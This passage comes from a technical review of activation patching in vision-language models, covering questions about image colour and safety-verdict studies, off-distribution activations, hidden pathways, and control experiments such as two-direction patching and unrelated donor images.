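*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used these pictures to find the parts of a model that determine which of the two answers it gives. It paired each recoloured picture with "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two of PaliGemma 2, and LLaVA-NeXT. They kept a picture only if the model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of the 467 pictures, depending on the model.

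They patched at the last token in both directions. Inserting a state from the "here" run into the "usually" run tests whether that state can change the answer from "red" to "blue", and the reverse patch tests the opposite change. They measured the scaled logit difference between the usual colour and the pictured one, and counted how often the model's top answer changed.

Most of the recovery built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. In LLaVA-NeXT, inserting "here" states changed half of the answers by layer 12, but inserting "usually" states did so only at layer 31. In the larger Qwen model, the corresponding layers were 18 and 21. The researchers conclude that models answer from the picture by default and need extra processing to answer from memory.

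They then patched individual attention heads and selected those whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. These made up 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, which they describe as a sparse circuit. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 4.6% of heads would fall beyond that cut-off, so the small percentage mostly reflects the choice of cut-off. Better evidence comes from setting the outputs of the heads that promote the switch to zero, which changed 68% to 96% of the "usually" answers and at most 7.5% of the "here" answers. Doing the same to the heads that worked against the switch changed at most 19% of either.

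This imbalance depends partly on what the researchers varied. The picture was identical in both runs, so a head that reads "blue" from the strawberry could have the same output in both, and patching would miss it, just as patching with the goat photograph missed the animal detector in the toy model. As a check, the researchers fixed the question, patched between the original and recoloured pictures, and deleted the heads this identified. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

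| Model | Heads found by changing the question: "usually" / "here" answers changed | Heads found by changing the picture: "usually" / "here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

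The researchers emphasize that the "here" answers still changed less often than the "usually" answers had in the main experiment, and conclude that visual answers are more robust. But the imbalance reverses in the first three models, where the heads found by changing the picture matter mainly for answers about the picture. In two of these models, deleting those heads changes about a third or more of these answers. Reporting the visible colour therefore also depends on particular heads, which comparing the questions largely missed.

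The "usually" answers may also have been easier to change. On recoloured pictures, the models answered only 18% to 56% of the "usually" questions correctly, so many of the answers that passed the filter probably had only a small logit margin. The same change in the logits would then change more of those answers. Reporting how much deleting the whole group of heads moved the logit difference would help to show whether the answers changed because their margins were small or because they depended on those heads.

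The researchers acknowledge that the asymmetry may come partly from how the model handles the two questions, not only from how it weighs the picture against memory. They propose pairing each of two questions with each of two pictures. If a head settles the conflict, its effect when the picture and memory disagree should be larger than the sum of the separate effects of the question and the picture.

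Patching the last token worked well here, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found almost no effect there when they patched between recoloured and original pictures. Their runs differed in colour, which they describe as spread over hundreds of image tokens. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, the colour is available in both runs and only the choice of answer has to change, which a model can settle at the last token.

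PaliGemma also behaved differently from the other models, and its attention scheme could explain why. In Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads attended more to the image for the "here" question, by 0.19 to 0.24 of their total attention on average. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image about equally for both questions, and the researchers infer that the information they extracted from it differed. We would expect this difference because PaliGemma's image tokens can take in the question. Patching those tokens between the two questions would test the explanation, and PaliGemma is the only one of the three families where such a patch could have an effect.

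### Instructions to use or ignore the picture

Li and colleagues used a more explicit instruction with their benchmark, WhatIfVis, which has 3,049 pictures that contradict world knowledge about surroundings, colour, number, size or weight. Many came from existing collections, including Visual CounterFact. Others were made with an image editor, and the researchers kept these only if two people each gave them the top rating for matching the description. The model receives the same picture and question twice, once with "Consider only the image to answer the question" and once with "Ignore the image to answer the question".

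Six models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, rarely followed both instructions for the same picture. They preferred the right answer 45.7% of the time when told to use the image and 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it, but did both for the same picture in only 14.7% of cases. The first two rates add up to 114.6%, so an overlap of 14.7% means the models almost never got both versions wrong. In about 85% of cases they preferred the same answer under both instructions, which leaves no change in preference for patching to explain.

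Li and colleagues solved this by fine-tuning the models on 1,136 examples about surroundings, which raised success on both instructions to 52.7% across all five kinds of question. They patched the attention outputs at the last token, in both directions, and searched for a continuous band of layers where patching changes the answer. All six models had such a band in their middle to upper layers. The widest covered 12 layers, from 10 to 21, in the smaller Qwen3.5 model.

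Fine-tuning might have created the band instead of revealing it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* avoided this risk by keeping only the few pictures that an unmodified model already handled, but this made its sample a selected one. To connect their result to the original models, Li and colleagues learned a single direction in the model's states at the layers they had located, then used it to steer the untuned models without any instruction in the prompt. Success rose from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. As with the directions that Lepori and colleagues searched for, this does not show that the original models normally use the direction, and Li and colleagues call it only "reachable".

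### Changing the words and changing the picture

None of these studies shows directly whether changing the words locates the same layers as changing the picture. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* comes closest, because it uses both kinds of corruption on the same three models. Besides edited images, it has 57 pairs of questions that share a photograph and differ in one word. For example, with a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not.

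The researchers patched only pairs where the model judged both versions correctly and the two prompts had the same length and differed at a single token. This left 36, 32 and 26 pairs for the three models. They inserted states from the safe run into the unsafe run and defined the handoff layer as the first layer at which restoring the last token recovers more than half of the safe verdict on average. The table shows this layer and the recovery just before and at the handoff.

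| Model | Number of layers | Handoff, words changed | Recovery before → at handoff | Handoff, picture changed | Recovery before → at handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 44 | 0.09 → 0.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 18 | 0.07 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 0.50 → 0.81 | 26 | 0.39 → 0.90 |

The handoff layers agree to within one layer, and patching in the opposite direction gives nearly the same numbers. The one-layer gaps probably mean little. At layer 44 of Qwen, recovery is 0.43 for words and 0.51 for pictures, which happen to fall on either side of the threshold. In Qwen and InternVL3, recovery rises more steeply when the picture changes than when the words do, which a single handoff number does not show.

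The changed word, like the edited region of a picture, matters in early layers and loses its influence by about the layer where the last token becomes the most influential position. The researchers also patched the tokens between the changed word and the end of the prompt when the words changed, and the most relevant word in the question when the picture changed, but these patches had little effect.

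The clearest difference is in the early layers, where restoring the changed word recovered nearly the whole verdict and restoring the edited part of the picture generally did not. A changed word enters the language model as one token, so restoring it early almost recreates the safe input, whereas the difference between two edited images is rarely confined to the marked tokens. The results could therefore differ even if the models process pictures and words in the same way.

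The models also resembled one another more in their early layers when the words changed than when the pictures were edited. The researchers compared which pairs caused similar internal changes in two models. The word pairs produced some agreement well before the handoff in every comparison, while the edited pictures produced almost none at that stage in the comparisons with Gemma. The researchers suggest that the early agreement may reflect a shared response to the substituted words, not to the danger.

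The researchers warn that these differences cannot be attributed solely to the difference between text and images, because the two sets also use different photographs and different wording for the safety instruction. Using the same scenes for both sets would remove that problem. For example, a researcher could start with a photograph of a traffic light, change "stop" to "go" in the question for one test and change only the light for the other, then compare the layers that each test identifies.

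## Whether corrupted images push activations off distribution

Critics of noise usually object that it pushes a model's activations off distribution, into states unlike those that occur in training. Golovanevsky et al. and Wang et al. both gave this as a reason for using counterfactual images. But three things can be unnatural: the corrupted input, the activations the model computes from it, and the mixture created by copying clean states into the corrupted run. Using a real photograph makes the input natural, and usually the activations too, but not the mixture.

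### Input, activations and mixture

A speckled image is an unnatural input, but a model can still compute fairly normal activations from it if the image encoder smooths the speckle away. Adding noise after the encoder leaves the image unchanged but can make the activations abnormal. For example, the 3σ noise that Liu, Zhong and colleagues added to visual tokens made a typical token vector about three times its usual length.

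Patching can produce unnatural activations even when both images are ordinary photographs. In the toy model of puppies and goats, the goat photograph gives A = 1, P = 0 and G = 1. Restoring P from the puppy photograph gives A = 1, P = 1 and G = 1, which represents an animal that looks entirely like a puppy and entirely like a goat. Neither photograph produces this combination, and probably no photograph of a single animal would.

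Grant and colleagues proved that such mixtures are almost unavoidable when a patch copies only some of the numbers in an activation vector. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, including the states (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that takes the first number from the first state and the second number from the second gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc because its distance from the centre is r√2, or about 1.41r. The proof covers almost any shape, because swaps always produce states inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take, and the only convex sets like that are boxes aligned with the axes.

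Image patching usually copies whole vectors, so each copied vector is natural by itself. But the proof still applies to all the visual tokens taken together. If we concatenate LLaVA's 576 visual tokens into one vector, restoring a single token replaces only some of its coordinates. The result might combine one token for a puppy's ear with 575 tokens for a goat on a hillside. The proof guarantees only that some mixtures leave the natural set. It doesn't show how far they go or whether they disrupt the rest of the model.

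The model's reaction depends partly on how different the two runs are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues expressed this as a limit on the interaction term, the gap between the two patching directions:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (curvature)

Both changes are distances between the clean and corrupted states, and the curvature measures how quickly the output's slope changes as the states move between their clean and corrupted values. If the later layers only add the two changes together, the interaction is zero, even if the mixture is unusual.

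In these experiments, the two patching directions agreed more closely when the inputs were more similar. When the two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both directions gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2 small's attention heads (correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the corruption replaced the names in a sentence with unrelated ones. All of these sentences are ordinary English, so a natural corrupted input does not guarantee that the two directions agree. By the same reasoning, two unrelated photographs should produce larger interactions than a photograph and a careful edit of it, although the experiments covered only text.

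### Similarity to the original picture

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much different corruptions shift images. They ran LLaVA's image encoder on each original picture and its corrupted version, took one feature vector for each whole picture, and computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors, where 1 means they point the same way. The table gives the average similarity for three of their seven question types.

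| Corruption | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region edit (V-SEAM) | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 10 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.792 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 30 | 0.633 | 0.815 | 0.743 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 50 | 0.503 | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 80 | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.488 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, strength 10 | 0.709 | 0.743 | 0.703 |
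| Salt-and-pepper noise, strength 80 | 0.314 | 0.584 | 0.519 |
| Masking | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.421 |
| Redrawing the whole picture by diffusion | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.559 |

Region edits have the highest similarity in every column, though mild Gaussian noise comes within 0.03 to 0.06 of them. This is good evidence that the edits leave most of the picture unchanged, as a counterfactual image must. But the similarity compares each corrupted picture with its own original, not with photographs in general, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to treat it as a measure of "distributional shift".

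An unrelated holiday photograph would score low against the original, even though it is a normal input. Mild noise scores 0.877 on the colour questions, even though it adds a fine random texture that clean photographs lack. The measure also gives lower scores to edits that make the intended change. An edit that changed nothing would score 1, and replacing a dog with a car has to move the features further than changing the shade of a shirt. Diffusion redrawing scores below mild noise in all three columns, but the model might process a redrawn picture as it would an ordinary photograph of a slightly different scene.

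The scores also depend on the pictures. Gaussian noise of strength 80 gives 0.345 for colour questions and 0.599 for indoor objects, although it should be about equally unnatural in both. The measure also covers only one vector per picture, taken at the end of the encoder, while LLaVA's language model, where the patching happens, receives 576.

A corrupted image's activation can be very similar to the original's and still be far off distribution. Suppose activations have two numbers, and across ordinary photographs the first has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The original picture gives (10, 10), an unrelated photograph gives (−10, 10), and a noisy copy of the original gives (10, 11). The cosine similarity to the original is 0 for the unrelated photograph and 0.999 for the noisy copy. But both of the unrelated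 photograph's numbers are within one standard deviation of their means, while the noisy copy's second number is ten standard deviations from its mean.

### Distance from ordinary activations

A proper measure of shift compares a state with the spread of states that ordinary inputs produce at the same layer and position. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the activation vector, μ is the average activation vector over ordinary inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. In the two-number example, where the numbers vary independently, D is 1 for the unrelated photograph and about 10 for the noisy copy.

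*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers during training, checks for off-distribution activations during patching. It estimates the mean and covariance of each component's activations from clean runs, then flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance D from the mean is above 2. For a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² averages d, so an ordinary 4,096-dimensional state in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA would have a D of about 64. Unless the library rescales the distance, it would flag nearly every activation in a model that large.

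The library then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score, and "harmless" otherwise. This rule labels any flagged component that matters as pernicious, even if it matters for the right reason.

Held-out data would give a better threshold. A researcher could run the model on several thousand ordinary photographs with the same form of question, set some aside, and measure how far the held-out states lie from the rest. The corrupted run would count as off distribution at a given layer if its distances exceeded those of, for example, 99% of the held-out photographs. With only a few hundred photographs, the covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse, so distances that rely on nearby examples are more practical. Grant and colleagues used several of these. One of them, local PCA distance, is the distance from the patched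 state to a flat surface fitted to the natural states nearest to a given point.

They also used the Earth Mover's distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of states into another, to measure the effect of three interventions in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search, which Lepori and colleagues used to separate colour from shape. In all three cases, the altered states lay further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states lay from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid. Most of the image studies instead simply copy a whole state from one run to another.

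Comparing attention patterns is an easier check. Zhang and Nanda, for example, found that noise spread out the name movers' attention. With images, a researcher could record how much of the last token's attention goes to the visual tokens, and how much of that falls on the object, for ordinary photographs and for the corrupted run. The comparison should cover many ordinary photographs, not just the clean one, because attention will fall on different patches in a picture of a goat than in a picture of a puppy.

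### The older debate about removing parts of a picture

Researchers who explain image classifiers faced the same problem years earlier. To test whether part of a picture mattered, they painted it grey or black and checked whether the prediction changed. If accuracy fell, the missing pixels might have carried information, or the classifier might have failed because it had never seen pictures with parts painted over.

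In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used retraining to separate the effect of lost information from that of distribution shift. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on normal pictures scored 76.68% on them but only 0.5% on the damaged ones. A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch on damaged pictures scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and only about 17% of the original drop remained after retraining. Pixel noise shows the same pattern in vision-language models. In a study by Bhutani and colleagues, a separate denoising network could correct more than half of the repairable errors.

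Hooker et al. introduced a test called remove and retrain in "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks". For each method that ranks pixels by importance, they removed the highest-ranked pixels, retrained the classifier five times and measured the fall in accuracy. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. They acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one the ranking was meant to explain.

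Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, rejected part of this argument. They argued that when replacing features changes a particular trained model's prediction, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. A model that had trained on such inputs would be a different model.

Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends on things it did not learn from the data. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token that never appeared in that training. The model's response to the mask token comes largely from its starting weights, its random seed and other training settings, and every importance score depends on that response. To fix this, they also trained text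 classifiers on copies of each input with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The same objection applies to patching with noise. The corrupted run's answer is the baseline for every patching effect, and a model's answer to a heavily noised picture may be just as arbitrary as its answer to a mask token. A researcher could test this by training LLaVA's adapter with two different random seeds and comparing the localizations from the two versions, once using noise and once using edited photographs. If Hase and colleagues are right, the localizations should agree less under noise. Retraining on corrupted pictures is less useful here than it was for classifiers, because patching is meant to explain an existing model, and a LLaVA trained on noised pictures might process ordinary ones differently.

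*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) showed that a classifier can respond strangely to unfamiliar inputs. Blacking out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm changed ResNet-50's prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. Across many photographs with half of the squares missing, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, so it seemed to be classifying the pattern of missing squares.

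This also damaged explanations from LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them on and off. Its explanations of ResNet-50 changed with the fill colour, and the regions it ranked most important under two different colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

Vision transformers process a picture as a set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens for the missing squares instead of feeding the network black ones. The transformer often kept its original prediction with large parts of the picture gone, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining on incomplete pictures greatly improved ResNet-50 but made little difference to the transformer.

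Dropping tokens could also serve as a corruption for patching. A researcher would remove the patches that cover an object before the image encoder runs, so that the encoder cannot spread information about the object to other tokens. The corrupted run would then have no states at the missing positions, so the researcher could restore only the question words and the last token. She would also need to keep the original position numbers so that the question does not shift forwards. LLaVA always receives 576 visual tokens, so a sequence with 33 missing would be slightly unusual. The classifier results suggest that transformers tolerate such gaps, but they don't show that LLaVA's language model does.

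### Patches that work through hidden pathways

Measuring how unusual a state is doesn't show whether the difference matters. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and Wv = 0 for some vector v, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the state h doesn't change the result. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output when a patch turns it on.

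In one of their examples, a hidden unit adds the first two numbers in a state, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero unless the result is positive. It outputs zero for every natural state of two classes, A and B. To turn a B state into an A state, they add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. This unit alone changes the network's answer to A, so the patch succeeds but shows nothing about how the network recognises natural A states. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* also added an average difference, between safe and unsafe last-token states, so the same problem could in principle affect its result.

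Hidden pathways can also cause errors that a test misses. In another example, a patch leaves the answer correct in one context but makes the network give a wrong answer in a second context, where it would normally be right. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched states diverge and repeating a patch in varied contexts.

Their remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to copy. They average natural states that already have the combination of features that the patch should create, and during learning they add a penalty for patched states that lie far from this average:

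penalty = ½ ‖patched − average‖² − ½ cos(patched, average)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the success rate. In an artificial task, learning from the penalty alone cut the Earth Mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. According to the paper, a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. Plain copying involves no learning, so the penalty does not apply, but the average could still serve as a reference point. For example, when Lepori and colleagues changed an orange cross to brown inside a model, they could have compared the result with the model's states for real brown crosses.

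Liu and Chen tested whether researchers can detect pernicious cases. They planted hidden units in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The units are silent on every test sentence, so they don't change the models' normal behaviour, but they can fire when a patch pushes later activations outside their natural range. Switching the planted units off shows whether a successful patch depended on them. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she".

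The patched state's distance from natural states was a poor guide to whether a patch had succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success through a planted pathway above a random genuine success, with 0.5 for guessing. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because patches that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

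They did better by looking at what happens after the patch. They recorded each later MLP neuron's activation range at the last token in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then reran the patched model with every neuron held inside its range and measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unusual. A more elaborate version, which also compared combinations with natural ones, helped in some models and failed in others.

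### Whether the shift spoils a localization

Patching can still identify the right layers or heads when activations are off distribution. If noise disturbs the whole network and lowers every component's recovery by the same factor, the patching map is fainter but has the same peaks. Restoring a state can also be shown to bring the answer back in the noised run even if that run is unnatural, but it is harder to infer from this that the state plays the same role when the model processes an ordinary photograph.

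The best evidence that ordinary patching is mostly safe comes from the unmodified models in Liu and Chen's study. When they copied a whole state from one ordinary sentence to another, no success in any model or task depended on out-of-range activity by more than a typical answer's margin. With the other standard methods, including distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes did. To check the test, they applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, where it detected 80% to 94% of the cases that drove individual neurons out of range.

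But the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the cases where only the combination was unusual, such as a mixture of a puppy's features and a goat's. So the test rarely detects the main risk of matched photographs. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss problems in the attention heads or at the visual tokens. Every run used ordinary English sentences, so the result supports counterfactual pictures but is not evidence about noise.

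Searching for a direction to patch is riskier than copying a state. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. They call these cases candidates because nobody can confirm the mechanism without planted pathways.

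The evidence on image noise is mixed, and the results seem to depend on how much of the network the researcher restores. The type of corruption hardly mattered when Bhutani and colleagues restored all the visual tokens at once. But in BLIP and GPT-2 small, where researchers restored single words or heads and left almost all of the unnatural states in place, noise changed the map beyond making it fainter.

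### Controls

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context and recommends control experiments that patch unrelated states. Several of these controls require little enough compute to run alongside any image patching study.

For noise and blur, the simplest control is to repeat the localization at three or four strengths, from the weakest that noticeably moves the logit difference to one that brings the model down to chance. If the peak stays at the same layer and only its height changes, the location probably does not depend on the corruption strength. If the peak moves steadily towards the last layers as the corruption increases, the map at any one strength is weak evidence about how the model processes ordinary pictures.

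Weak corruptions are useful here even when they rarely change the model's answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched state of single heads from its clean value to its counterfactual value and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The two patching directions should therefore give the most similar results when the corruption is weak. The raw logit difference is the safer score in that case, because the scaled effect becomes unstable.

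Patching from an unrelated image tests whether a patch works because of what the clean state contains or only because it disturbs the corrupted run. In the toy model, let a photograph of a car give A = 0, P = 0 and G = 0. The logit difference between "puppy" and "goat" is −2 in the goat run and 2 in the clean run. Copying P from the puppy photograph into the goat run raises it to 0, a recovery of 0.5, but copying P from the car photograph does nothing. Copying G from either photograph gives a recovery of 0.5. So patching P works only if the donor image shows a puppy, while patching G works with any donor that doesn't show a goat. G's effect is still a real part of how the toy model decides, and subtracting the effect of the car patch would hide it.

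Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, ran controls of this kind on LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP. Thube kept the image fixed, changed the statement about it, and took patches from runs where the model correctly rejected a false statement. In CLIP, states from the matching run moved the image towards the correct text more than states from random runs did, so the effect depended on the content of the patch. In LLaVA, patches repaired 23% of the wrong answers, and Thube reports that the effects survived the controls. The reported locations are harder to trust because Thube places the strongest effects in LLaVA's "cross-attention" layers, and LLaVA-1.5 has no such layers. Thube also acknowledges that transplanted states can have distributional side effects.

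The donor state should come from the same layer and position as the clean one, because typical activations differ between positions. With yes-or-no questions, about half of random donors will have the right answer by chance, so a researcher should group donors by the answer the model gave. An unrelated picture with the same answer is also informative. If a "yes" about a chair restores a "yes" about a dog, the state encodes the answer rather than information about the dog. Mismatched donors can give a clear result, as in Singh and Krishna's radar experiment, where patching 64 neurons with clean activations from a different scene made the reconstruction worse.

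Patching in both directions helps because it changes which part of the run is unnatural. When a researcher restores one clean state in a noised run, that state is normal and nearly everything around it is not. When she inserts one noised state into a clean run, the surroundings are normal, and the later layers have to deal with a single odd input. A component that matters in both directions is less likely to owe its score to the condition of the rest of the network. The difference between the two directions is the interaction:

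interaction = [Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the component corrupted)] − [Y(corrupted, with the component clean) − Y(corrupted)]

where Y is the output score. Computing it takes only one extra patched run per component for each pair of inputs. In the toy model with three possible answers, feature A scored 0.16 in one direction and 0.28 in the other, an interaction of −0.12, although nothing in that model is faulty.

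A large interaction is therefore a reason to examine a component more closely, not to discard it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the main name movers fail. Corrupting a backup head in a clean run has little effect because the main heads still work, but restoring it in a corrupted run has a larger effect. This redundancy is part of how the model normally works. A researcher could distinguish it from a reaction to noise by measuring each head's interaction twice, once with a noised image and once with an edited photograph. Redundant heads should show the interaction under both corruptions, while an interaction that appears only under noise is more likely to come from unnatural activations.
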